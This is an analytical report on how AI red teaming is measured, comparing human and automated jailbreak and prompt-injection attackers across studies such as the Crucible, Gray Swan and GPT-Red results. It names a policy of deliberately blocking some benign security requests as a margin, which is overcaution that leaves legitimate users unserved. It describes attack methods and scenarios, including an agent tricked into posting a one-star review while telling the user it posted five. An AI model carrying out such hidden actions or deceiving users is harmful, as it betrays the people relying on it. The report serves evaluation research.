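Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because most replies in a safety test are harmless, so two judges who label most replies harmless will often agree by chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two AI judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of replies about whether the target had given harmful help. They would have agreed on about 85% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.67.

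That study also compared its main judge with a person. *Chain of Risk* (2026) and *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, made similar comparisons. Their results look much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*:

| Study | Replies judged | Automated judge | Human reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185, with extra unsafe ones | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One person | κ = 0.86 |
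| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500, sampled across models | Majority of five models | Majority of three people | κ = 0.78 on harm |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80, a balanced sample of reasoning and final replies | Two small models | Three people | Same score from 1 to 5 for 87% of final replies |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 2,746, half of them harmful | Four classifiers and specialised judges | Human labels | Slightly better than guessing |

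In *Chain of Risk*, the AI judges agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the people agreed with one another a little more than the AI judges agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.84.

The poor results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are largely due to which replies it included. The researchers attacked four models and asked people to label only the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these 6,642 replies harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced set of the labelled replies. Using only flagged replies had removed most ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise. The harmless replies that remained had all been wrongly flagged by one judge, and similar judges were likely to make the same mistake. The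 study therefore shows how well those judges can give a second opinion on suspicious replies, which is much harder than judging all replies.

The judges were also older open models, the newest from 2024. The general-purpose models in the other studies are more capable, and current models are more capable still. No study in the table tests a current frontier model as a judge of replies from an attacker trained to fool it, which is the test that would matter most for a system like GPT-Red.

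Even a high kappa would not show that a judge is good enough for the clinic. The judge in the worked example, which catches 90% of failures and has a 5% false alarm rate, would get a kappa of 0.85 on a sample that was half failures, about as good as the best result in the table. On the clinic's conversations, only 1% of which are failures, the same judge's kappa would be 0.25. Researchers have good reason to include plenty of failures in a small sample, but they should then report s and f separately so that others can work out what to expect when failures are rare.

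Agreement also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges assess replies to about 350 queries. Some queries concerned violence, crime or self-harm, and others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The researchers translated each reply into five languages and checked whether a judge's verdict changed. Five judges' verdicts varied enough to calculate a chance-corrected score in both groups, and all five judged safety more consistently in the violence group. In the advice group, one judge gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time but had a chance-corrected score of only 0.09. Such low scores are partly an artefact of the measure, which is unreliable when nearly every verdict is the same.

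Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice replies as unsafe, reasoning that an AI model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges mostly accepted them. The instructions asked whether a reply was safe but didn't say whether giving financial advice was acceptable, so the judges may have read the replies similarly and applied different rules. The same problem could arise at a clinic that forbids its assistant to give medical advice, where one judge might count "Try to rest the knee until your appointment" as medical advice and another might see it as politeness.

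### When people disagree

Checking a model judge against human judges assumes that the humans know the right answer. At the second generative red team event at DEF CON, in August 2024, the human judges were still working out the rules as they applied them.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event where 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. To win a prize, a participant had to show that the model departed from its documentation. AI Village, which hosted the event, wrote a *Rubric* for it that graded reports partly on whether the flaw was low, a concern or a violation. CSET (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess every submission by hand.

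The judges had to decide which outputs were truly harmful. Sometimes this depended on the user's intent, because a refusal might be wrong if the user wanted the information for a harmless purpose. Sometimes it depended on the country, since some religious images are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel consulted legal experts, and members had to look up whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous. The organisers also supplied some automated scoring, which McGregor and colleagues say was "more confusing than useful".

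The standard of proof changed during the event as well. Most participants submitted single prompts that had worked once, while the judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. On the first day the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single cases, alongside $500 for systematic ones. So many jailbreaks arrived that by the end of that day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The changes frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to demonstrate general failures and won $2,350. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation could be read as supporting this use, so the panel rewrote it to exclude legal advice.

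A model judge trained on the first morning's verdicts would have been out of date by the evening. The people's standards changed because they were still making policy, not because they were careless, and in each difficult report they found something their policy didn't cover.

Raters can also disagree because of who they are. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a process designed at Google DeepMind to make use of this. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model and tried to make it break a particular rule. For attacks aimed at a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs.

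Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own score and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings because a majority vote can discard the rating of the only person who recognised an insult.

To test the effect of matching, they also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. They report that matched raters were more sensitive to harm. This could mean that matched raters caught more real failures or that they raised more false alarms, and there is no independent answer key to settle which. The best argument for trusting the matched raters is that they are more likely to know the stereotypes in question, as the Singapore contest also suggested.

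This affects the error formula too, because s and f have no meaning until someone decides whose labels define a failure. If addiction nurses would count 3% of the clinic's conversations as failures and software contractors would count 1%, calibration cannot show which figure is the true p.

### Disputed lines in cybersecurity

Requests for help with cybersecurity cause a different kind of disagreement, because the conversation often lacks the information needed to settle it. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, analysed 2,390 real interactions from a US student competition in defending computer networks. It found that a single prompt rarely reveals whether the user is an attacker or a defender, because both use the same tools and vocabulary.

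In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk group includes writing exploits, which security professionals do as part of their jobs. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It planned to block these requests until it had better ways to give only trusted users access, and it deliberately blocks some benign requests as a safety margin. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a penetration tester's refused request and still disagree on whether the refusal was a failure, if one judged the model against Anthropic's policy and the other against the tester's needs.

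Oathout and colleagues reduce such disputes by scoring the request and the reply separately. Graders score the request before they see the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Scoring the reply alone would give a working scanner for security holes the same rating whatever the request. With both scores, the scanner is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

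Severity can also change with time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. Today the same output scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. NIST advises evaluators to store human labels for reuse, but labels like this one should be reused only for a limited time.

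### Which disagreements are noise?

A simple way to investigate why raters disagree is to show them the same conversation again a week later. If their own verdicts change, much of the disagreement is probably noise, and averaging more ratings will reduce it. If their verdicts stay the same, researchers can ask for their reasons and supply any missing fact or rule. Raters who then agree were working from incomplete instructions. If they still disagree, and the split follows their profession or background, an average would hide the difference between groups, which is the most useful part of the result.

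Suppose a software contractor and an addiction nurse both rate the reply "I can't share details of her appointments." The contractor records a correct refusal and the nurse records a serious breach. Averaging their ratings would make the reply look borderline, and it would probably end up near the bottom of the list of things to fix. But the nurse can explain in one sentence that the reply confirms the woman is a patient, and the contractor would very likely agree. The clinic can add that sentence to the rubric, and a model judge can then look for the same leak in all 10,000 conversations.

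## What makes a comparison of people and machines fair?

The same set of attacks can have a success rate of 2%, 49% or 100%, depending on what researchers count, even if every verdict is correct. The figures come from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Its owner, Dreadnode, sells tools for automated red teaming. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), written by Dreadnode staff, analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of the site's challenges. In many of these challenges, the user has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret.

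| What researchers count | Success on Crucible | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.97% | How likely is one message to work? |
| Pairings of one user with one challenge | 48.79% | How likely is one person to succeed before giving up? |
| Challenges that anybody solved | 100% | Can a crowd do it at all? |

A comparison is unfair if it takes the people's figure from one row and the machine's from another. For the clinic, the middle row is closest to the threat from a patient's former partner, who is one person willing to keep trying for a while. A company that sold the same booking assistant to thousands of clinics would have to worry about the bottom row.

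A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt, which isn't always obvious. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked AI agents. Contestants could try an attack and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all the attacks they tried, or 12.8% of those they submitted.

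Success per attempt also depends heavily on who is trying. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total. The hardest challenge took up a quarter of all attempts and had a success rate of 0.03%. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, contestants attacking one model succeeded in 9.3% of submissions when it had no defence and 23.8% when a filter protected it. A filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the people who attacked the filtered version were probably more skilled or had already worked out what to do.

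### How attempts add up

An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.98^50). That attacker therefore looks about 32 times as good as an identical attacker who gets only one attempt.

Published comparisons have made the mistake of giving one method more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which a new jailbreak method achieved 89% of its goals and an established method 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, while the established one had a single try. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who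 didn't.

In one study, researchers sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with its replies set to vary a lot. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 tries per goal, the best method scored 88% on the same model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a person or program that can't beat plain repetition has shown very little skill as an attacker.

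The formula predicts real attacks poorly, mainly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but 50 attempts per scenario would break only 44% of the scenarios, and no number of attempts would break more than half.

The error can be large. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, people made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5% of the attempts worked. The formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but contestants broke only 13 of the 37, or 35%. The difference may partly be because they spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

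*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that, for any single prompt, the chance that every jailbreak attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average chance across many prompts falls far more slowly because a few prompts are very resistant. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of this slower decline but also attributes it to differences between prompts. Testers therefore can't use the average success rate from a short test to calculate what a longer one would find.

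Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from refusals improves, while one who has run out of ideas might reword the same trick forty times, which may be worth little more than trying it once.

### What has to match

A fair comparison has to match, or at least report, how many queries each side makes, how much time and money it spends, what it knows about the target, what feedback it gets, how skilled it is, and how often it can start again from scratch.

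A comparison can favour people by giving them more attempts than the machine. Nasr and colleagues compared contestants with a search program on 29 scenarios. Contestants broke all of them and the program broke 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to about 500 people could try each one, while the program had a single run. If each person had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 400 people would succeed 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect that the program would have done much better with several independent runs.

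Changing how many tries and fresh starts each method gets can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. The rewriting method scored higher, 64% to 32%, when it had five searches of up to five rounds each and the fictional method had one try. When the rewriting method had one search and the fictional method had five tries, so that each could get at most five replies, the fictional method scored higher, 66% to 16%. The test covered only 50 requests to one small, old model, and it can't separate the effect of more tries from that of more fresh starts because it changed both together.

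**Knowledge and feedback.** Nasr and colleagues' contestants didn't know that the target might have a defence. When the program attacked targets protected by a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which it could use to measure its progress. This favoured the program, but the difference in restarts favoured the people, and nobody knows how far these advantages cancel out.

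The contestants and the program also had different goals. The contest gave higher scores to shorter attacks and paid $200 for the shortest one that worked on each challenge. Some contestants must have spent time shortening attacks that already worked, while the program only had to find ones that worked.

The result of a comparison depends on how skilled the people are. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the program and two did worse, so a researcher could claim a win for either side. The average score in an open contest mostly reflects beginners, and the best score among several hundred people partly reflects luck. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, four of the five most widely reusable attack templates each came from a single contestant. For most practical purposes, the right comparison is with the people a company would otherwise hire.

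**Time.** Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 70 Crucible challenges in *AIRTBench* and report that the agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard ones. On one challenge, people who succeeded took 1,296.5 hours on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. The human average equals 54 full days and probably includes many nights and weekends, because Mulla and colleagues' study of the same site measures time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including all breaks. The agent's 8.9 minutes leave out its failures, and it solved that challenge in only one run out of ten.

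The agents' overall scores depend on restarts too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61% of the challenges at least once in ten runs, but succeeded in 47% of individual runs.

**Queries and money.** A program can send a message for a tiny fraction of what a person's time costs, so a comparison usually can't match both the number of messages and the budget. Matching the number of messages gives the person a far larger budget, while the program gets far more messages if the budgets are matched. Nguyen and colleagues note that costs can differ even when the target gives the same number of replies, because some methods also call other models to write and assess their attacks.

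The cost of human attackers is hard to measure in a contest. Dziemian and colleagues' $40,000 prize pool works out at about 15 cents per attempt, but this leaves out the hours of everyone who won nothing. For a trained attacker such as GPT-Red, the cost depends on how many products its training cost will be spread across. OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had broken 84% of a contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for people, but did not give the number of attempts, hours or dollars for either side.

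### Did automation help on Crucible?

Mulla and colleagues report success rates across pairings of a user with a challenge. Users succeeded in 69.5% of pairings when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. Only 347 of about 6,600 pairings involved any automation. In 160 of these, the user relied on automation alone, and 76.9% succeeded. In the other 187, the user also worked by hand, and 63.1% succeeded.

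In this study, "automated" meant that a person was running a script. Crucible provides sample code for sending messages from a program, but the user still chose the challenge, wrote or adapted the script, and decided when to stop. In one case, a user's script made 614 attempts before a chatbot revealed the contents of a protected database table. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about how an attacker model would do on its own.

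Nobody asked the users whether they had used a script. Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the records:

1. They divided each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes.
2. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They labelled another 159 sessions by reading them.
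3. They trained a classifier on those labels. It relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
4. They had two AI models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the sessions that the classifier found suspicious, and labelled a session automated if either model thought it was.
5. They counted a whole pairing as automated if it contained even one automated session.

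This procedure makes persistent users more likely to be labelled "automated". Anyone who sends a thousand requests gets that label by definition, and each extra session is another chance to get it. A user who gives up after three tries is labelled "manual", as is one who would have written a script if the challenge had been harder. But persistence also raises the chance of success, with or without a script.

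Automated sessions included many more attempts than manual ones, though the exact difference is unclear. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. Across 868 automated sessions, the first figure would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is right, the dataset total leaves roughly 72 attempts per automated session. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 72 attempts 77% of the time. The number of attempts alone could therefore produce a larger gap in success rates than the study found.

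Skill is another likely cause. People who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably know more about security than the average user, and 41% of Crucible's users never solved anything. Mixed pairings may have had a lower success rate than purely automated ones because some users turned to a script only after failing by hand.

Script users' advantage does not seem to come from picking easier challenges. If it did, people working by hand should have done equally well on those challenges. But weighting the manual success rates by how often people used automation on each challenge gives about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted figure. The advantage comes from something about the users or their methods, and we can't tell which from the study.

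Manual work was faster when it succeeded. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although those medians give a ratio of 7.7. They warn of selection bias in the comparison, because someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a script, so the automated cases are mostly harder.

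The times for single challenges are even less reliable. In one challenge, where users had to extract a secret, manual work was faster by the median (3.9 minutes, against 25.8 with automation) but far slower by the average (321 hours, against 0.6 with automation). A few people who came back after weeks away could easily cause this. For the database challenge, the study's text reports that automation was twice as fast as manual work, but its results table shows that nobody solved the challenge by hand.

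The study is good evidence that people who use scripts succeed more often, but weak evidence that the scripts cause the higher success rate. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result. To their credit, Mulla and colleagues published enough detail for readers to find most of these problems.

### A comparison that would settle more

The most important change would be to assign methods at random. Suppose researchers build 40 new scenarios around the clinic's booking assistant and recruit 40 professional red teamers. Each person attacks ten scenarios, five by hand and five with automated tools, and the researchers draw lots to decide which scenarios get which method. Skilled and persistent people then contribute equally to both methods, which removes the main weakness of the Crucible study. An attacker model works through all 40 scenarios with no human help beyond the written instructions.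 A simple program that repeats the plain request serves as the baseline.

In a fair comparison, the people and the attacker model get the same description of the assistant, the same goals and the same feedback, which might be only the assistant's reply. Nobody gets a bonus for short attacks. People must spend a full hour on each scenario unless they succeed sooner, so that giving up early isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. The judges don't know whether a person or the model wrote each attack.

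If 40 people each attempt ten scenarios, and ten people attempt each scenario, researchers should also run the attacker model ten times independently on each scenario. They can then compare how often one person succeeds with how often one run does, and how often at least one of ten people succeeds with how often at least one of ten runs does. If the model does well in single runs but gains little from the other nine, its runs are probably repeating the same attacks.

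This design would take up to 400 hours of skilled work and would still miss small differences. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs by AI attackers, estimates that 30 runs per side give about an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, roughly 50% against 86%. An equal chance of detecting 50% against 60% would take about 390 independent trials per side, but this design has only 200 pairings for each of the two human methods. The ten attempts on each scenario are also not independent, so adding scenarios would help more than adding attempts.

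The researchers should log the time and cost of every attempt. They should also count the hours people spend writing the attacker model's instructions and building its copy of the clinic. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of budgets. Here that would mean three curves of the share of scenarios broken, plotted against messages sent, hours spent and dollars spent.

The curves for people and machines may well cross. People might be ahead after 20 messages and the attacker model after 2,000. The former partner might send fifty messages through the public chat window before the clinic noticed him, so the clinic should judge the danger he poses by the first curve at fifty messages. To decide whether to hire a tester or rent a program, it should look at the third curve at the amount it can afford to spend before the assistant goes live.

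## Given a fixed goal, who finds more working attacks?

In 2024, experienced people got past AI safeguards far more often than automated attacks did. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its attacker model had beaten human contestants by 84% to 13%. Automated attackers improved greatly between those dates, but part of the reversal comes from a change in how researchers counted the people's successes.

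### Conversations against single messages, 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red teamers at Scale AI with six automated attacks. Both pursued the same 240 harmful goals from HarmBench against four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each version had a different defence against jailbreaks.

For each goal, one person had up to 30 minutes. If that person only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the attacks that reviewers approved. The automated side got credit for a goal if any of its six attacks achieved it.

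On the three open defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people achieved 70.4% of the goals. CYGNET's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks in their own tests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A successful attack took a person 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

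People also did better at recovering hazardous biology knowledge that developers had tried to erase from a model through "unlearning". The attackers tried to get the model to answer 43 questions. In 240 hours of work, people with no technical experience in biosecurity beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points.

The experiment changed both the attacker and the number of messages allowed, since people could hold a conversation while every automated attack sent a single message. Almost 92% of the people's successes on the HarmBench goals took more than one message, but this doesn't show how well they would have done with only one, since they had no reason to limit themselves. The automated side also had an advantage, because two of its attacks could use the target's internal workings. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison. They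 also say human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks.

In the same study, CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, one of the open defences, but people broke it more often than they broke RR. A developer who chose between them using only the automated results would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

Programs soon caught up against defences like RR, which uses a technique called circuit breakers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The attacker learned partly from the target model's word probabilities, which someone using a chat window can't see.

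### A crowd against a search program, October 2025

The same paper reports a contest with more than 500 participants. Each challenge paired an ordinary task for an AI agent with something the attacker wanted it to do. Contestants wrote text to plant in material the agent would read. The top scorer received $8,000.

In 29 scenarios, each combining a model with a defence, Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with their search program:

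| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best of the three contestants who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The best contestant beat the program by about two scenarios. People also seemed to need fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50. But that number is for one person, and 400 people sending 50 queries each would send 20,000 in total.

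The program's success depended heavily on the target. In a larger set of tests against models protected by "spotlighting", the defence that marks off the text a model should trust, it succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% on GPT-5 Mini. It also tended to stop making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so more queries would have helped mainly if they had been used to start new attempts. Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated methods.

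### The contest that became the human baseline

OpenAI and others have used Gray Swan's late 2025 contest as a human baseline, although no machine competed in it. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review of a product. The attacker controls the text of an earlier review and has to make the assistant post a one-star review while telling the user that it posted five stars.

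The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although most attempts failed, the contestants together broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The 50 most active people did about 88% of the work, so the results come mostly from a small group.

The rules made the attackers' job easier than usual. Contestants saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. When the researchers replayed stored attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

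### What does GPT-Red's 84% against 13% compare?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of this contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It announced in July 2026 that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, and news outlets such as The Decoder and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated those figures as shares of scenarios. However, Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in their paper in terms of average attack success rates, which can be far lower than the share of scenarios broken.

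The contest's data show that people broke GPT-5.1 in well over 13% of scenarios, the share suggested by the simplest reading of the results. Dziemian and colleagues built a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. It contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, so people must have broken that model in at least 13 scenarios, which is 32% even if all 41 were open to them. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the contest's second main wave.

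Other readings can be checked in the same way:

| What the 13% might count | What the contest's data show | Could it be 13%? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which anybody broke GPT-5.1 | At least 32% | No |
| All attempts on GPT-5.1 | No model's rate was above 8.5% | No |
| Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, run on it again | At least half worked again | No |
| Attacks that contestants submitted for judging | 12.8% across all models | Possibly |
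| Attacks that had beaten various models, replayed on GPT-5.1 | Between 2.5% and 53% for the targets with published figures | Yes |

The last reading seems the most likely. Wallace and colleagues describe a dataset of scenarios with human-written attacks. They removed each attack and had GPT-5.5 or GPT-Red write a new one. Gray Swan had shared with OpenAI the attacks on OpenAI's models and on models with downloadable weights, so contestants had probably written many of them for a target other than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement says that people and GPT-Red both attacked GPT-5.1, which is true of the second wave but doesn't show which attacks produced the 13%.

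If this reading is right, the comparison sets a fixed list of human attacks against a machine that adapts to its target. Nasr and colleagues' tests of stock attacks showed that fixed lists do badly in such comparisons, whoever wrote them. The human figure also depends on which attacks are averaged. Most of the attacks in the contest's collection had beaten only the weaker models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest, including GPT-5.1. So even the best human attacks, replayed unchanged, probably fall well short of 84%, but they succeed at least three times as often as the human average of 13%.

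It is unknown how GPT-Red compares with the whole crowd, because contestants may have broken anywhere from a third of the scenarios to nearly all of them, depending on how many the second wave opened for GPT-5.1.

### How much did practice on the target help?

GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before choosing one. Contestants could also test theirs, and made four attempts for every one they submitted. But GPT-Red may have learned more from each attempt. In training, it often had access to the target's word probabilities, and it could get feedback from AI judges after each trial. Contestants could read the agent's response to each attempt, but they got a verdict only when they submitted the attack. Wallace and colleagues don't specify whether GPT-Red had the word probabilities or the judges' feedback in the copy of the contest.

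The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which could easily have included GPT-5.1.

To see what practice and training contributed, Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, the model from which they had built GPT-Red, on the same scenarios. GPT-5.5, a leading model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target. It did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. Most of GPT-Red's 71-point lead over people must therefore come from practice on the target and from its training.

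Another experiment suggests that the training matters most when the target is hard to attack. In a test with no human participants, OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks, carrying lessons from one task to the next. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Wallace and colleagues warn in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red better than human red teamers in every respect. For example, people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

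### GPT-5.6 against both kinds of attack

OpenAI also used the contest to test GPT-5.6, the model it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the stored human attacks worked on it. GPT-Red, which could write and test new attacks against GPT-5.6, had an average success rate of just under 4%. That rate had fallen with each release since GPT-5.3.

A developer who had only the human attacks would have concluded that GPT-5.6 was immune. But the comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at attacking GPT-5.6, because the contestants had written their attacks months earlier for older models. A fair test would let people attack GPT-5.6 directly and revise their attacks as they went, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

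The result of just under 4% may also understate what another automated attacker could do. GPT-Red had finished its training before GPT-5.6 existed, while GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks. The effect is clearest for attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The Decoder puts GPT-Red's success rate at about 3.8% and points out that a sizeable number of attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The crowd's results on Opus 4.5 support this, since they broke 13 scenarios with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. However, OpenAI ran its test without the additional safeguards around its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

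### An independent test on the same scenarios

Outside OpenAI, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, used the contest's scenarios to test an attacker that doesn't depend on a huge training run. They built PIMiner at Pennsylvania State University out of ordinary Claude models that keep notes. It works like this:

1. PIMiner starts with an empty library of strategies.
2. For each practice scenario, one model picks up to three relevant strategies from the library. If none fits, the attacker starts from scratch.
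3. An attacker model makes up to ten attempts, reading the results of earlier ones. It also gets a summary of what has worked in other scenarios against the same target.
4. After a batch of scenarios, another model turns the successes into new or improved strategies and records where the old ones failed.

PIMiner practised against four models on 20 of the contest's scenarios and 20 from another benchmark. The researchers then froze the library and tested PIMiner on the contest's other 21 scenarios. In these tests, it received only the target's final output and whether the attack had worked.

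Within ten attempts, PIMiner broke GPT-5.1 in 13 of 21 scenarios (61.9%), though it had never practised on that model. PIMiner did this without access to the target's word probabilities, which makes it less likely that GPT-Red's high score depended on them. The practice cost about $20 in queries to the targets, excluding subscriptions for the attacker's own models.

PIMiner's first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in 28.6% of scenarios, which Wang and colleagues contrast with the contestants' success rate of 1.0% per attempt. This comparison somewhat overstates PIMiner's advantage, because PIMiner had practised on Sonnet 4.5 in other scenarios, while the contestants' figure includes attempts by beginners and trial runs that nobody expected to work.

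A better comparison would give both sides ten attempts. Nobody has run that test, but the contest's averages allow a rough estimate if we treat each human attempt as independent:

| Target | PIMiner, within ten attempts | Ten average human attempts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 5% |

The estimate probably overstates human performance, because it ignores that some scenarios are much harder than others. Even so, PIMiner shows no advantage on Opus 4.5. It broke that model in 1 of 21 scenarios, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 24%.

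The human crowd, by comparison, broke Opus 4.5 in 35% of its scenarios. This is the clearest result from 2026 in which people remained ahead, but contestants made hundreds of attempts on Opus 4.5 per scenario, while PIMiner could make only ten. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether PIMiner would close the gap with more attempts or keep failing in the same scenarios.

*Render Before Reading* (September 2026) also collected attacks from people and machines, but to test a defence that shows the model untrusted text as an image. People submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of them worked on at least one model. In the main test on banking tasks, the researchers pooled these with attacks from two automated methods and replayed them all. Pooling makes sense when testing a defence, because it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the attack that breaks it.

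### What reversed the ranking?

The simplest explanation is that the attacking models became much better. In a post on protecting its Atlas browser from prompt injection, OpenAI says it trained leading models directly as attackers, so that gains in reasoning and planning carry over to the attacks. GPT-5.5's performance without access to the target fits this explanation.

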